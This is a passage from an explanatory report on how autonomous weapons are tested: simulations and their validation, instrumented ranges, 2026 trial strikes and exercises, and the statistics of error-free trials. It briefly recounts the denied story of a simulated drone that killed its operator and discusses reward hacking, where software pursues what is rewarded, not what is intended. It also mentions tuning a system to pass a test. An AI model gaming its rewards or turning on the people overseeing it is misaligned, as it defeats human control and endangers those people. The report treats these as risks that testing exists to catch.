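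Combat seems to have a far larger effect. The British analyst David Rowland noticed that defenders' rifle fire almost always stopped attacks in laser trials, whereas attacks had often succeeded in real battles. He compared the trials with more than 100 small battles from the Boer War and the two World Wars. According to Dupuy's *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (1990), troops performed seven to ten times worse under real fire than in the trials. Elsewhere Dupuy described the same figure as a fall from the weapons' theoretical effectiveness, which would make the gap between exercise and battle smaller. He concluded that field exercises are useless for validating combat models.

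That conclusion is too sweeping for autonomous weapons, because fear doesn't affect a machine's aim. If a robot and a rifleman score equally in a laser exercise, the robot may well shoot better than the rifleman in battle. But enemy soldiers will still be afraid, so they will probably stay hidden longer and fire back less than they did in the exercise. The robot would then face less danger and have more trouble finding them.

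Some soldiers in real combat will also surrender. *The effect of combat degradation on the urban battle* (1991), which compared real urban fighting with field trials, discusses surrender as one of the extra effects to account for. Soldiers in an exercise have little reason to surrender, because being hit only makes their harness beep. Unless testers script a surrender, a robot could go through weeks of mock battles without encountering anyone who is trying to give up.

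## What can simulation show about a weapon's targeting?

Testers can simulate soldiers surrendering or an armoured ambulance parked between two tanks, and run each scene ten thousand times in different light and smoke without hurting anyone. But a simulation contains only what its makers put into it, and they may have got some of it wrong. How far its results apply to war depends on how closely someone has compared it with real weapons in real places.

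### Four kinds of simulation

The main kinds differ in how much of the real weapon they include.

| Kind | What is real | Good for | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded or synthetic images | The targeting software | Comparing software versions on identical scenes | A recording doesn't react to the weapon |
| Hardware in the loop | The weapon's computer, sometimes its sensor | Finding delays and crashes | Wind, vibration, real light |
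| Full battle simulation | At most the software | Large battles, many repetitions | Anything its makers left out |
| Live, virtual and constructive | Some vehicles and people | Putting a real vehicle in a large battle | Often, whether the sensor would recognise a target |

In the simplest kind of simulation, engineers feed pictures to the targeting software and log what it classifies as a target. Recordings from real flights include real glare, dust and sensor faults, while computer-generated images allow cleaner comparisons. An engineer can replace a tank with an ambulance without changing anything else in the picture, and if the software still classifies it as a target, it can't tell the two apart in that scene. But recorded video can't show what a drone would see if it flew lower for a second look. To test that, engineers need a simulator that redraws the view as the drone moves.

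Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect the weapon's own computer to a simulated scene and catch faults that would not appear on a fast desktop machine. If a drone's processor takes 0.3 seconds to classify each picture and the drone is diving at 50 metres a second, it travels 15 metres before it can react to a crew member climbing out with raised hands. These tests are slower than software-only simulation because an hour of simulated flight takes an hour on real hardware.

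A full battle simulation, which militaries call constructive, generates the forces on both sides in software. It can show how twenty drones divide up forty targets, or what happens when half the drones lose radio contact. To save computing time, it may leave out images and use a fixed figure for recognition, such as a 90 percent chance of recognising a tank at 500 metres. It then can't test recognition, because the recognition rate is an input, much like the lethality figures that testers supply for laser gear.

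Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real equipment, people in simulators and computer-generated forces in one scenario. A real drone might fly over an empty range while its computer receives signals from simulated missile batteries. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more investment in this kind of threat insertion. What it can show about targeting depends on where the simulated objects enter the system. The weapon still has to recognise objects that arrive as raw sensor data, but a test that supplies labels such as "tank, 800 metres" skips recognition, which is the hardest step.

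### Rare and dangerous cases

Simulation is most useful where a live test would be impossible or would put people at risk. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) allows it in operational tests when real threats or targets aren't available, or when a live event would be too large or too dangerous. The safety condition covers scenes with civilians in the line of fire.

Someone still has to think of the scenes that a simulation will test. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone that was following a person on an electric scooter. When a dog crossed the path, the drone switched to following the dog and hit a tree. Few developers would have thought to test for that. The researchers built a program in which language models write test scenes for small drones,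 drawing on 205 past incidents from British accident investigators, NASA and Wikipedia. People check each scene before it runs, and the realism of the fog or the buildings still depends on the simulator. The repository of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate's draft defence bill could supply similar material for weapons.

A simulation can estimate how often a weapon errs in a rare situation, but not how often that situation will arise in a war, because the testers choose how often it appears in the simulation. If the drone attacks the ambulance in 3 percent of the simulated scenes in which one stands beside a tank, that rate helps a commander who knows that an ambulance is there. It doesn't predict how many ambulances the drone would hit in a war, which also depends on how often ambulances stop beside tanks.

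The best-known story of a simulated weapon turning dangerous is false. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in Britain about a simulated drone trained to destroy missile sites. He said the drone killed its operator for telling it to stop and, after further training, attacked the communications tower instead. Demarest's *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reported that the Air Force denied running any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reported that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military.

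Hamilton still called the outcome plausible, and the mechanism behind it is real. Software trained by trial and error learns to do whatever its developers reward, which may differ from what they want. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) warns that when developers add extra rewards for apparently good behaviour, they often encourage something they didn't intend. A simulator is a good place to look for such faults, but a thought experiment can't show how often they occur in any actual weapon.

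### Verification, validation and accreditation

The US military requires three checks on a simulation, which the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) defines. Verification establishes whether the program matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation establishes how accurately it represents the real world for a specific use. Accreditation is the official certification that it is acceptable for that use. For an operational test, the process goes roughly like this:

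1. **State the use.** Testers write down the question, such as how often the drone dives on lorries over farmland in daylight.
2. **Set the criteria.** The service's operational test agency decides at the outset how much uncertainty it will accept.
3. **Verify.** Engineers check the program against its description. If a tank's engine should lose half its heat in 40 minutes, the simulated engine has to do the same.
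4. **Collect live data.** Testers fly the real drone in matching conditions. They can't validate the simulation with data that developers used to build or tune it.
5. **Validate.** Analysts compare the live and simulated results and estimate the error.
6. **Accredit.** The agency certifies the simulation for the stated use, or refuses.

A simulation can pass verification, which checks that the program matches its specification, and still fail validation, which checks that it matches the real world. If the specification says that engines lose half their heat in 40 minutes, but real engines take 15, a program that follows the specification will overstate the drone's ability to find parked tanks. Accreditation for one use also doesn't cover another, because a simulator that is accurate over farmland may be badly wrong over a town.

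The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a simulated foreign force is accurate, so the quality of the simulated enemy depends on the available intelligence. DOT&E reported that recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two threat models validated by the intelligence agencies for use in operational tests. The Department of Defense also names authorities for terrain, medical models and each service's own forces. It names none for simulated civilians, although how a weapon performs around them may depend heavily on how they look and move.

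### Discrepancy and noise

A simple equation describes the gap between a simulation and reality:

**real result = simulated result + discrepancy + noise**

Each term applies to one set of conditions, such as daylight over open ground. Noise is chance variation: the same drone might find 84 tanks in its first hundred passes and 88 in the next hundred. More live passes would average this out. The discrepancy is a consistent error in the simulation, such as simulated engines that cool more slowly than real ones. Running the simulation more often doesn't reduce this error, and testers can measure it only by comparing simulated results with live ones.

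In this made-up example, testers simulate the armour-hunting drone at three levels of tree cover and fly 100 live passes over tanks at two of those levels.

| Tree cover | Simulation: tanks found | Live trial: tanks found | Estimated discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% | −8 points |
| 30% | 85% | 65% | −20 points |
| 60% | 78% | No trial | Unknown |

The simulator overestimates how many tanks the drone finds, apparently by more among trees. This trend is uncertain because each live figure comes from only 100 passes, so chance alone could shift it by 7 to 9 points. At 60 percent cover, the simulator predicts that the drone will find 78 percent of the tanks, and the testers have to guess how far off that is. If the discrepancy stays at 20 points, the drone will find 58 percent. If it keeps growing at the same rate, it will reach 32 points and the drone will find 46 percent. Or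 dense woods may defeat the sensor in some way that scattered trees don't. A million more simulated passes would estimate the simulator's 78 percent to within a tenth of a point, but they wouldn't help the testers choose between these possibilities.

The Department of Defense therefore wants testers to plan live trials that keep extrapolation to a minimum. Where no live data exist, testers can vary the simulation's assumptions to see which ones matter, compare it with a more detailed model, ask experts or validate its parts separately. Well-established physics sometimes lets them extend a result to new conditions. A lack of live data doesn't always prevent accreditation, so much depends on the test agency's judgement.

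A small error in a simulator's predictions can matter a great deal for civilians. If the simulator predicts that the drone will mistake 0.5 percent of civilian vehicles for tanks and the true figure is 2 percent, the error is 1.5 percentage points. In the district with 990 civilian vehicles, the drones would then attack about twenty of them instead of five.

### Training on synthetic images

Errors in a simulation can also end up in the weapon if developers train its software on synthetic images. A computer-drawn tank may have edges that are too sharp, or the same pattern of engine heat every time. The software can learn these quirks, just as it could learn to look for goggles in a paintball trial. If testers then create the test images with the same graphics program, those images will have the same quirks, and the software's score will stay high. This mistake is possible under Department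 of Defense Manual 5000.101, which permits a wholly synthetic test set.

To measure the loss from training on synthetic images, developers can train one copy of the software on synthetic images and another on real ones, then test both on real images that neither has seen. Suppose the first copy scores 97 percent on new synthetic images but 75 percent on the real ones, and the second scores 90 percent on the same real ones. The loss is 15 points, the difference between the two copies' scores on the real images. The first copy's drop from 97 to 75 percent overstates the loss because the real images were also fairly hard for the second copy.

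This comparison requires real pictures of the target. Developers are most tempted to use synthetic images for an enemy's newest vehicle because few real pictures of it exist, but that shortage also leaves few pictures for checking the result.

### From AlphaDogfight to the X-62A

Air combat is one of the few fields in which the public can follow combat software from simulation to a real vehicle. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, recruited eight teams to write software for simulated dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft). The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the arena and supplied practice opponents, ranging from a program that flew straight and level to one that had learned by fighting copies of itself.

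At the first trial, in November 2019, the teams' programs struggled just to fly. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reported that at the final, in August 2020, a program from the small company Heron Systems beat an F-16 pilot 5–0. Heron had trained the program, Falco, for about five weeks on billions of dogfights against 102 other programs, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. The pilot, call sign Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16.

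Falco flew and aimed extremely well, but it had little targeting to do. The simulator gave it perfect information about both aircraft, so it never had to find or identify its opponent. It didn't have to decide when to fire either, because the organisers had replaced the gun with a cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet long, and an aircraft took damage whenever it was inside its opponent's cone. Of the six steps of an engagement, the contest left out nearly all those that make an autonomous weapon hard to trust. DeMay and colleagues explain that Banger's headset gave him information meant to match Falco's, which made the contest fairer but no more realistic.

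Other features of the set-up favoured one side or the other. Banger sat in a chair, so he didn't have to endure the g-forces of tight turns. But years of training under safety rules had taught him to stay at least 500 feet from other aircraft and to avoid certain head-on shots. The simulation enforced neither rule, and Aviation Week reported that both aircraft routinely broke them. It's hard to say how much of the 5–0 score depended on these conditions. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, told Fortune (2020) that pilots "never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone."

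DARPA then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly with safety pilots on board. The first flights under AI control took place in December 2022, less than three years after the programs had fought in simulation, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the aircraft had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when it flew against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

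Over those 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 per flight. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* described almost daily reprogramming during three periods of testing. The line count is a poor measure of how much the simulator differed from real flight, because some of the changes may have added new manoeuvres or safety rules. Still, it suggests that developers should expect to revise software after moving it from a simulator to an aircraft.

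The flights were good evidence that such software can fly a fighter safely near another aircraft, at least with a pilot ready to take over, but they were weaker evidence about combat. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said who had won the live dogfights, according to The Washington Times (2024), and the opponent was a known aircraft, so nobody had to identify it. In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force rode in the AI-piloted jet, as Johns Hopkins APL announced, and DARPA's *ACE* mentions further combat demonstrations that year. In its review for fiscal 2025, DOT&E was still asking the Pentagon to invest in credible synthetic ranges for autonomous systems, where testers could run a weapon's real hardware and software in realistic conditions.

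### The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment

Testing of the F-35 fighter showed that simulation can supply part of an operational test that no range could. Testers needed to know how the aircraft would fare against many modern air defences at once, but they couldn't assemble enough of them in the open air, so they used the Joint Simulation Environment, a detailed simulator of the F-35 and its enemies. DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* credits the simulator with making adequate testing possible. DOT&E's report on the aircraft, completed in early 2024, informed the decision to begin full-rate production.

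The F-35 simulator took a long time to build. In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt, Guertin and Robert recount that the first team underestimated the work, and that the Pentagon abandoned the original design and started again. By the time the simulator was ready, manufacturers had built more than 1,000 F-35s, so faults that testers found were more expensive to correct. The writers, two of whom (Schmidt and Guertin) used to run DOT&E, call the finished simulator a gold standard, but they argue that digital models can't yet replace live trials, and that a model with small errors can produce dangerously optimistic results.

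The F-35's success probably carries over better to some autonomous weapons than to others. Radar waves and missiles follow well-understood physics, so testers have some basis for extending live results to a larger battle. They might be able to do the same for a weapon that homes in on radars. But they have no comparable laws for predicting what a farmer will do when a drone appears over a field with tanks in it, so a simulation of that scene depends much more on its makers' assumptions.

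Even a good simulator goes out of date as new weapons appear. DOT&E warns that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can produce validated, detailed models of them. The office also wants the Joint Simulation Environment to include more aircraft, emitters and weapons on both sides, so that it can represent the first night of a war against a major power.

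## What do test ranges and field exercises show?

Test ranges use real machines in real weather, so testers don't have to estimate how fast an engine cools or how far a camera can see through fog. They still need an accurate record of what happened, and an instrumented range collects most of it automatically with trackers on the vehicles, receivers and cameras on the ground, and a recorder on the weapon.

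### What an instrumented range records

A good range records where everything was at each moment, what the weapon's sensors picked up, when the weapon fired and what each object really was. Instruments can log the positions, sensor data and shots, but a person usually has to enter the identities, for example by noting before the test that vehicle 7 is an ambulance. Testers call the combined record "ground truth", and without it they can judge the weapon's performance only from its own logs.

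Suppose a drone's log lists ten attacks on tanks, each with more than 90 percent confidence. The ground truth shows that it attacked eight tanks, a lorry and a decoy, and flew past four other tanks. Its precision was therefore 80 percent and its recall 67 percent. From the log alone, both figures would have appeared to be 100 percent, because the software classified all ten targets as tanks and had no record of the four it never detected. If the sensor data show that a barn hid two of those four from the camera, the drone found 80 percent of the tanks it could have seen.

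Small errors in position data can make a trial hard to score. If a drone breaks off its dive above a tank and an ambulance parked 5 metres apart, analysts can't tell which one it was attacking from a tracker with a 10-metre error. If the clocks in a lorry's tracker and the drone's recorder disagree by one second, a lorry driving at 15 metres a second will appear 15 metres from its true position. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, reported for fiscal 2024 that the quality of position data varied from range to range, and sometimes between aircraft in the same test, which made it hard to reconstruct ground truth. Ranges also had too few instruments for recording radio signals, so analysts often couldn't establish why a radar or jammer had performed badly.

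Some ranges can also remove "dead" participants during a mock battle. Their equipment combines the live positions of aircraft and ground forces with a model of each weapon to work out whether a shot would have killed its target. If a "destroyed" missile battery kept firing, it would "shoot down" drones that would have survived in a war. The removals are only as accurate as the weapon models. DOT&E wants the armed services to connect more autonomous systems to this equipment.

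### Demonstrations, experiments, exercises and tests

News reports tend to call any event on a range a test, but the events have different purposes.

| Event | Purpose | Who sets the conditions | What happens to failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Show that something can work | Usually its maker or sponsor | Often nobody outside hears of them |
| Experiment | Find out what a system or idea can do | The organisers | They are useful results, but may stay internal |
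| Training exercise | Prepare a unit for war | Trainers and the opposing force | Trainers discuss the unit's mistakes; equipment faults may go unrecorded |
| Operational test | Judge whether a system is fit for use | Testers, under an agreed plan | Testers report them to whoever decides on the purchase |

In practice the categories overlap, so an event's label isn't enough to judge how much the event can prove. It helps to ask what would have happened if the weapon had failed. Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, reported that two types of German attack drone had passed trials in November, a step towards delivery. Failure could have delayed delivery, so passing is useful evidence, at least about the requirements the trials covered.

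Company publicity can make an experiment look like a passed test. Singsit (2026), in *ARX Robotics validates GEREON autonomous fleet in major US Army trials*, wrote that the company had demonstrated the "operational potential" of its ground robots at a US Army experiment, a much weaker claim than the headline's "validates".

### Two strikes in January 2026

A Swedish test in January 2026 comes closest to a public trial of a complete autonomous weapon. A small drone, BAE Systems' ALMA with software from the Swedish company Scaleout, flew over a snow-covered test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechRadar story, people defined the mission, set its parameters and pressed a button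 to start it. A pilot stood by but never had to take over. The original story, Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person.

The drone's radio link stayed open throughout. That was a sensible precaution, but it makes the strike weak evidence of how the drone would behave after losing contact. The risk of losing contact is the main military reason for letting the drone choose targets.

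Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) gives more technical detail but may describe a different flight. The demonstration it describes took place at Karlskoga, where BAE held its winter event, but it names a different drone, the Airolit S1, and different targets (a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle). The company sets the mission "deep in the Swedish arctic". Karlskoga is about 800 kilometres south of the Arctic Circle, but the temperature was −18°C and there was heavy fog.

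Scaleout's software estimates distance from a single camera by using the known size of each type of vehicle:

**distance = focal length × real height ÷ height in the image**

The software then averages successive estimates, giving more weight to those with higher confidence. Scaleout reports that the combined estimate came within 1 to 2 metres of the target's true position, an error that can be measured only when that position is known. But the method depends on classifying the vehicle correctly. If the software mistakes a vehicle 2 metres tall for one 3 metres tall, it will overestimate the distance by 50 percent. The accuracy figure therefore probably describes correctly identified targets.

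The drone chooses between targets with a weighted formula, which Scaleout doesn't publish. The choice of weights can change which target it attacks. Suppose a similar drone multiplied each target's military value by the confidence of its identification. A possible missile launcher worth 10 points, identified with 40 percent confidence, would score 4. An army lorry worth 3 points, identified with 95 percent confidence, would score 2.85. The drone would attack the launcher unless its designers had set a minimum confidence above 40 percent.

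A trial of target selection should therefore include objects that resemble valuable targets but aren't. Neither company seems to have published whether the Swedish range contained any, how many flights the drones made or how often they chose the wrong target. Scaleout acknowledges that the fog "challenged" its detection models but gives no figure. BAE's press release about the three-day event, which involved about 20 companies, didn't mention the strike, according to InternetUA.

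The Florida strike had more explosives but less autonomy. On 8 January, troops at Camp Blanding launched four small drones towards a column of inflatable tanks. One drone led the other three to their targets, which exploded at almost the same time. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reported that a single operator commanded the drones, and that a defence official, when asked, didn't specify whether or how the drones had used AI. The strike was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project to develop ways to fight with and against AI.

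The software company Auterion gave more detail about its part in the Florida work. According to Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program*, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the lethal strikes, while Auterion's software flew the drones, kept them in formation and guided them onto their targets. If the operator picked out the individual tanks, the drones were semi-autonomous under US rules, and the event is no evidence that software can tell a tank from anything else. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026) dates the company's demonstration to 13 January and reports three drones, so there may have been two events, or one of the reported dates may be wrong.

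Auterion's partner, Kraken Kinetics, supplied warheads designed to pierce heavy armour, but an inflatable tank has no armour to test them on. It also can't drive away or shoot back. Autonomy Global nevertheless concludes that a small unit with such drones can now halt mechanised formations. The Florida strike supports the narrower claim that one person can direct several armed drones onto separate stationary targets at about the same time. Nobody published the number of attempts or explained who could have stopped a drone that flew the wrong way.

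### Searches in England and Kentucky

In June 2026, British, American and Australian soldiers working under the AUKUS security partnership tested swarms of drones on Salisbury Plain that looked for targets but didn't attack them. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) reports that soldiers assigned a search area and launched up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises. The drones divided the area between them, scanned it and sent pictures to the operators. It rained almost continuously, and the targets were in woodland, which is much harder to search than desert.

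According to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), teams from three countries spent two weeks preparing and one week flying missions, mainly to find out how well their systems shared data. In the army's view, the biggest achievement was a system that let the countries' swarms exchange information instantly. The countries also had to agree on what a swarm may and may not do before it takes action.

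The soldiers and scientists retrained the recognition software during the event, as people checked what it had found. This is a good way to improve a model, but it can make the test results misleading. If the final missions covered the same woods and vehicles, the software could have improved by learning those particular clearings. A score from a wood the model had never seen would be more convincing. The Australians mention "a series of assessed missions", but neither military has published a score, a count of false alarms or a description of the targets. They also do not identify a safety pilot, though the operators received the pictures and the swarms had no reported weapons.

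DARPA's event at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026 had a clearer script. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes four robotic vehicles searching hilly ground. One climbed a hill while the other three waited. Halfway up, it detected a potential target and stopped. Two others moved forward in support, and then a simulated rocket strike hit a target about 300 yards away. US European Command had asked for the experiment to explore whether robots could find enemy forces ahead of its troops. The organisers chose Fort Knox partly because its terrain resembles Europe's.

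商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), a report from Taiwan, reports that an operator received satellite imagery of a simulated threat and then sent the team to investigate. The robots therefore had to find something where the operator already expected it. That is a realistic task for a scout, but it is easier than searching a whole valley that may contain no enemy.

A human operator also "has to approve any type of engagement", according to DARPA's account, which Tom's Hardware quoted in November in *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. The experiment therefore tested driving, detection and teamwork, but not autonomous decisions to attack. The published accounts don't include how often the robots stopped for a harmless object, how many rehearsals they had or whether the operator ever rejected a target. Information about rejections would be especially useful, because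 an operator who sees only genuine targets never has to reject one. DARPA planned a further test in December to get soldiers' opinions.

### What ranges lack and what safety rules forbid

Organisers who want a harder test may lack suitable targets. In its fiscal 2024 report, DOT&E warned that the Pentagon didn't have the numbers and types of target surrogates (objects that stand in for real targets) it needed to assess weapons in realistic combat conditions. DOT&E wanted movable vehicle shells that reflect radar like the real vehicles and carry the same coatings and camouflage nets. A year later it also asked for decoys. An inflatable tank has roughly the right shape, but testing a weapon that also uses radar or heat to find targets requires a surrogate that matches the real vehicle's radar and heat signatures too.

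DOT&E also asked for ranges where swarms of uncrewed systems can operate safely, with radio frequencies set aside for them and instruments that record their effect on a mission. Ranges also need more airspace, because modern weapons can reach far beyond what is available. A loitering weapon that could search for an hour in war may have to turn back at the edge of a range after a few minutes, and the trial would then show little about what it does late in a search.

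Some tests would be too dangerous even on a perfect range. A target drone that imitates an anti-ship missile is not allowed to fly directly at a crewed ship, or even close enough to test the ship's defences realistically. The US Navy therefore mounts the defences on a remote-controlled retired destroyer. This reproduces the ship very well but the crew less well, because in war they would have seconds to decide whether to stop an automatic gun while a missile was flying at them. The destroyer is nearing the end of its service life, and the Navy will need a replacement.

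Torpedo tests normally leave out the final approach and impact too. The Navy sets an unarmed torpedo to pass safely above or below the target submarine, which shows only how well the torpedo searches for and follows its target. Tests in which a drone breaks off its dive at the last moment have the same limitation. The Navy has been looking into using old submarines as moving targets that its torpedoes can hit.

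Rules also vary between bases. Nathan Ecelbarger, whose US National Drone Association helped run the Camp Blanding demonstration, told DefenseScoop that "restrictions and red tape" had prevented this kind of testing at many military sites. Some of those restrictions presumably protect people from explosives and stray drones, but they also limit the range of test conditions.

### Army ranges for companies

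In August 2026 the US Army made it easier for companies to use test ranges. Sampson (2026), in *Army opens test ranges to private industry*, reported that firms could now request time at five sites, even without an existing government partnership: Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, West Cibola Range in Arizona, Camp Shelby in Mississippi, Camp Grayling in Michigan and a training centre in Morocco. Dugway offers tests of long-range weapons, while West Cibola was at first open only to drones and defences against them. Companies apply through a website that lists what each range can test, but the Army doesn't guarantee a place or a date.

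Camp Grayling was also due to begin hosting an event, probably every quarter, where companies try their equipment against radio disruption modelled on the war in Ukraine. This could be a much better test for a small firm that has flown its drone only without radio disruption. The event could also make products easier to compare, if every company faced the same disruption and the Army recorded their results the same way.

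Wider access to test ranges doesn't solve the problem of selective reporting. If a company makes twelve flights and publishes a film of only the best one, the film is a demonstration rather than a test, however good the range. A buyer would learn more from the records of all twelve, including which objects were on the range and what the company changed between flights.

### What exercises reveal

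Despite these weaknesses, exercises are still worth funding because they can expose failures that larger datasets and better simulators might miss. A weapon can recognise every picture correctly and still fail because its battery overheats, its data don't reach the right headquarters or a tired soldier can't work the controls. Exercises are good at exposing such failures because hundreds of people and machines have to work together, often for days.

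In the largest recent trial of this kind, Project Convergence Capstone 6, nearly 10,000 troops from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand evaluated more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations. It ran from 20 to 29 July 2026 at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* reported that temperatures reached 50.5°C. Lithium-ion batteries in drones and other robots struggled in the heat, and one drone malfunctioned in an early test. Testing recognition software on stored images would not have revealed either problem.

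The organisers set the dates, the place and the two sides, but the opposing regiment could choose its own actions. Brigadier Karen Peek, a British commander, said this made the event more demanding than a scripted simulation. Colonel Jim Howard, who runs the British Army's trials group, said heavy jamming had helped commanders find the limits of new systems and ways to work without reliable communications. Both officers have an interest in defending their exercises, but the battery problems support their claims.

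An enemy who acts freely also makes the results harder to interpret. If a drone finds more targets on Tuesday than on Monday, engineers may have improved its software, or the enemy may have hidden less carefully. So many technologies shared ten days that organisers probably could not repeat each scene often enough to tell these explanations apart.

The exercise produced little public evidence about machines choosing targets. An Altius-600, a drone that can reportedly complete a mission by itself, searched for potential targets and then received directions, presumably from an operator, to attack one. An autonomous Canadian Cessna provided surveillance from above. Hürriyet Daily News gives no figures for correct or mistaken detections and doesn't identify who could have called off the attack. The US Army said the results would help it decide what to develop or buy, so it may hold much better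 data than it has released.

In a smaller exercise in April 2026, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division practised breaking through a fortified position at Fort Polk, Louisiana. DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put 'steel' between soldiers and the breach* (2026) reported that one company sent 25 attack drones against bunkers, machine guns and barbed wire. Other drones targeted the enemy's electronic equipment and dropped smoke, and two ground robots carried explosives forward to clear mines and the remaining wire. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said every target had been hit by the time the riflemen arrived.

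The breach used 35 drones. The brigade had 228 attack drones for the whole exercise, enough for about six such attacks, and Bell said the challenge was to avoid running out. The division had made more than half of them itself, but its soldiers need about a day to build two, so replacing 35 would take more than two weeks. Autonomy wouldn't remove this problem and might make it worse, since drones that choose their own targets could use up the supply faster than a commander expects. Bell also concluded that the Army needs drones simple enough for a young soldier to use after 48 hours awake.

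## How many trials would be enough?

A large exercise may put a weapon in the same situation only a few times, so it can't show how often the weapon makes a rare mistake. The number of trials needed depends on how rare the mistake has to be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a weapon has the same probability, p, of an unintended engagement in every trial, and the trials are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds in the next. It gets through one trial without an error with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. If testers see no errors at all, they can ask how large p could be before a clean record became implausible. By convention, they draw the line at a 5 percent chance and solve:

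**(1 − p)^n = 0.05**

If a weapon completes n trial runs without an error, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its error rate is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 error-free runs, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 error-free runs.

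A small trial without errors can't rule out a high error rate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives an upper limit on the error rate of 13.9 percent after 20 trials without an error and 5.8 percent after 50. The drone in the desert trial spared all ten trucks, but its true error rate could still have been as high as 26 percent. The rule of three gives 30 percent because it overstates the limit in very small samples. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that never appeared in a trial, and they also use the rule of three, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

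The 95 percent is how often the method works. If a weapon's true error rate were 1 percent, about one series of 300 runs in twenty would still show no errors by luck. A company that ran 14 such series without disclosing it would have an even chance of getting at least one error-free series to show a buyer. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that developers may also tune a system to pass. They could set the confidence a drone needs to attack so high that it attacks almost nothing. Buyers can make the developer commit to that setting before the test, but then somebody also has to decide beforehand what happens if the weapon fails.

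A weapon whose error rate is below the limit can easily fail such a test. If its true rate is 0.5 percent, half the limit, it has only about a 22 percent chance of completing 300 runs without an error. Testers can allow one error, but they then need about 470 runs to support the same claim.

Showing that a failure rate is very low can take an impractical number of trials. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates that a self-driving car would need to drive about 844 million miles without a failure to show that it fails half as often as a human driver. The rule of three gives half that distance, and a safety factor of two doubles it.

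### Why repeated runs count for less

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and weapons trials seldom are. If a drone flies past the same parked lorry a hundred times on one afternoon, the light, the background and the lorry barely change. A drone that recognises the lorry once will probably recognise it every time. Statisticians have a formula for the number of independent trials that such a set is worth:

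**effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)**

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation within scenarios: 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always end the same way. For 1,000 clean runs made up of 10 scenarios repeated 100 times, the formula gives:

| Correlation (r) | Effective number of runs | Upper limit on the error rate (3 ÷ effective number) |
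|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 503 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 92 | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 48 | 6.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 30% |

At a correlation of 0.1, the thousand runs provide as much information as about 92 independent runs, so the limit is eleven times as high as it would be if all thousand were independent. If the testers had instead run 500 scenarios twice each, the thousand runs would have been equivalent to 909 independent ones.

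Nobody seems to have published a value of r for an autonomous weapon. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations between 0 and 0.20 for groups of people, such as students in a seminar, but repeated runs of the same software may well be more alike. *LEAF* (2026), a test of AI models that control robots, reran tasks that the robots had failed. The two runs had the same outcome in 54 of 60 pairs with Opus 5.5 and in 52 of 72 with Sonnet 5.5. Agreement within pairs isn't the same measure as r, but it suggests that a rerun often adds less information than a new task.

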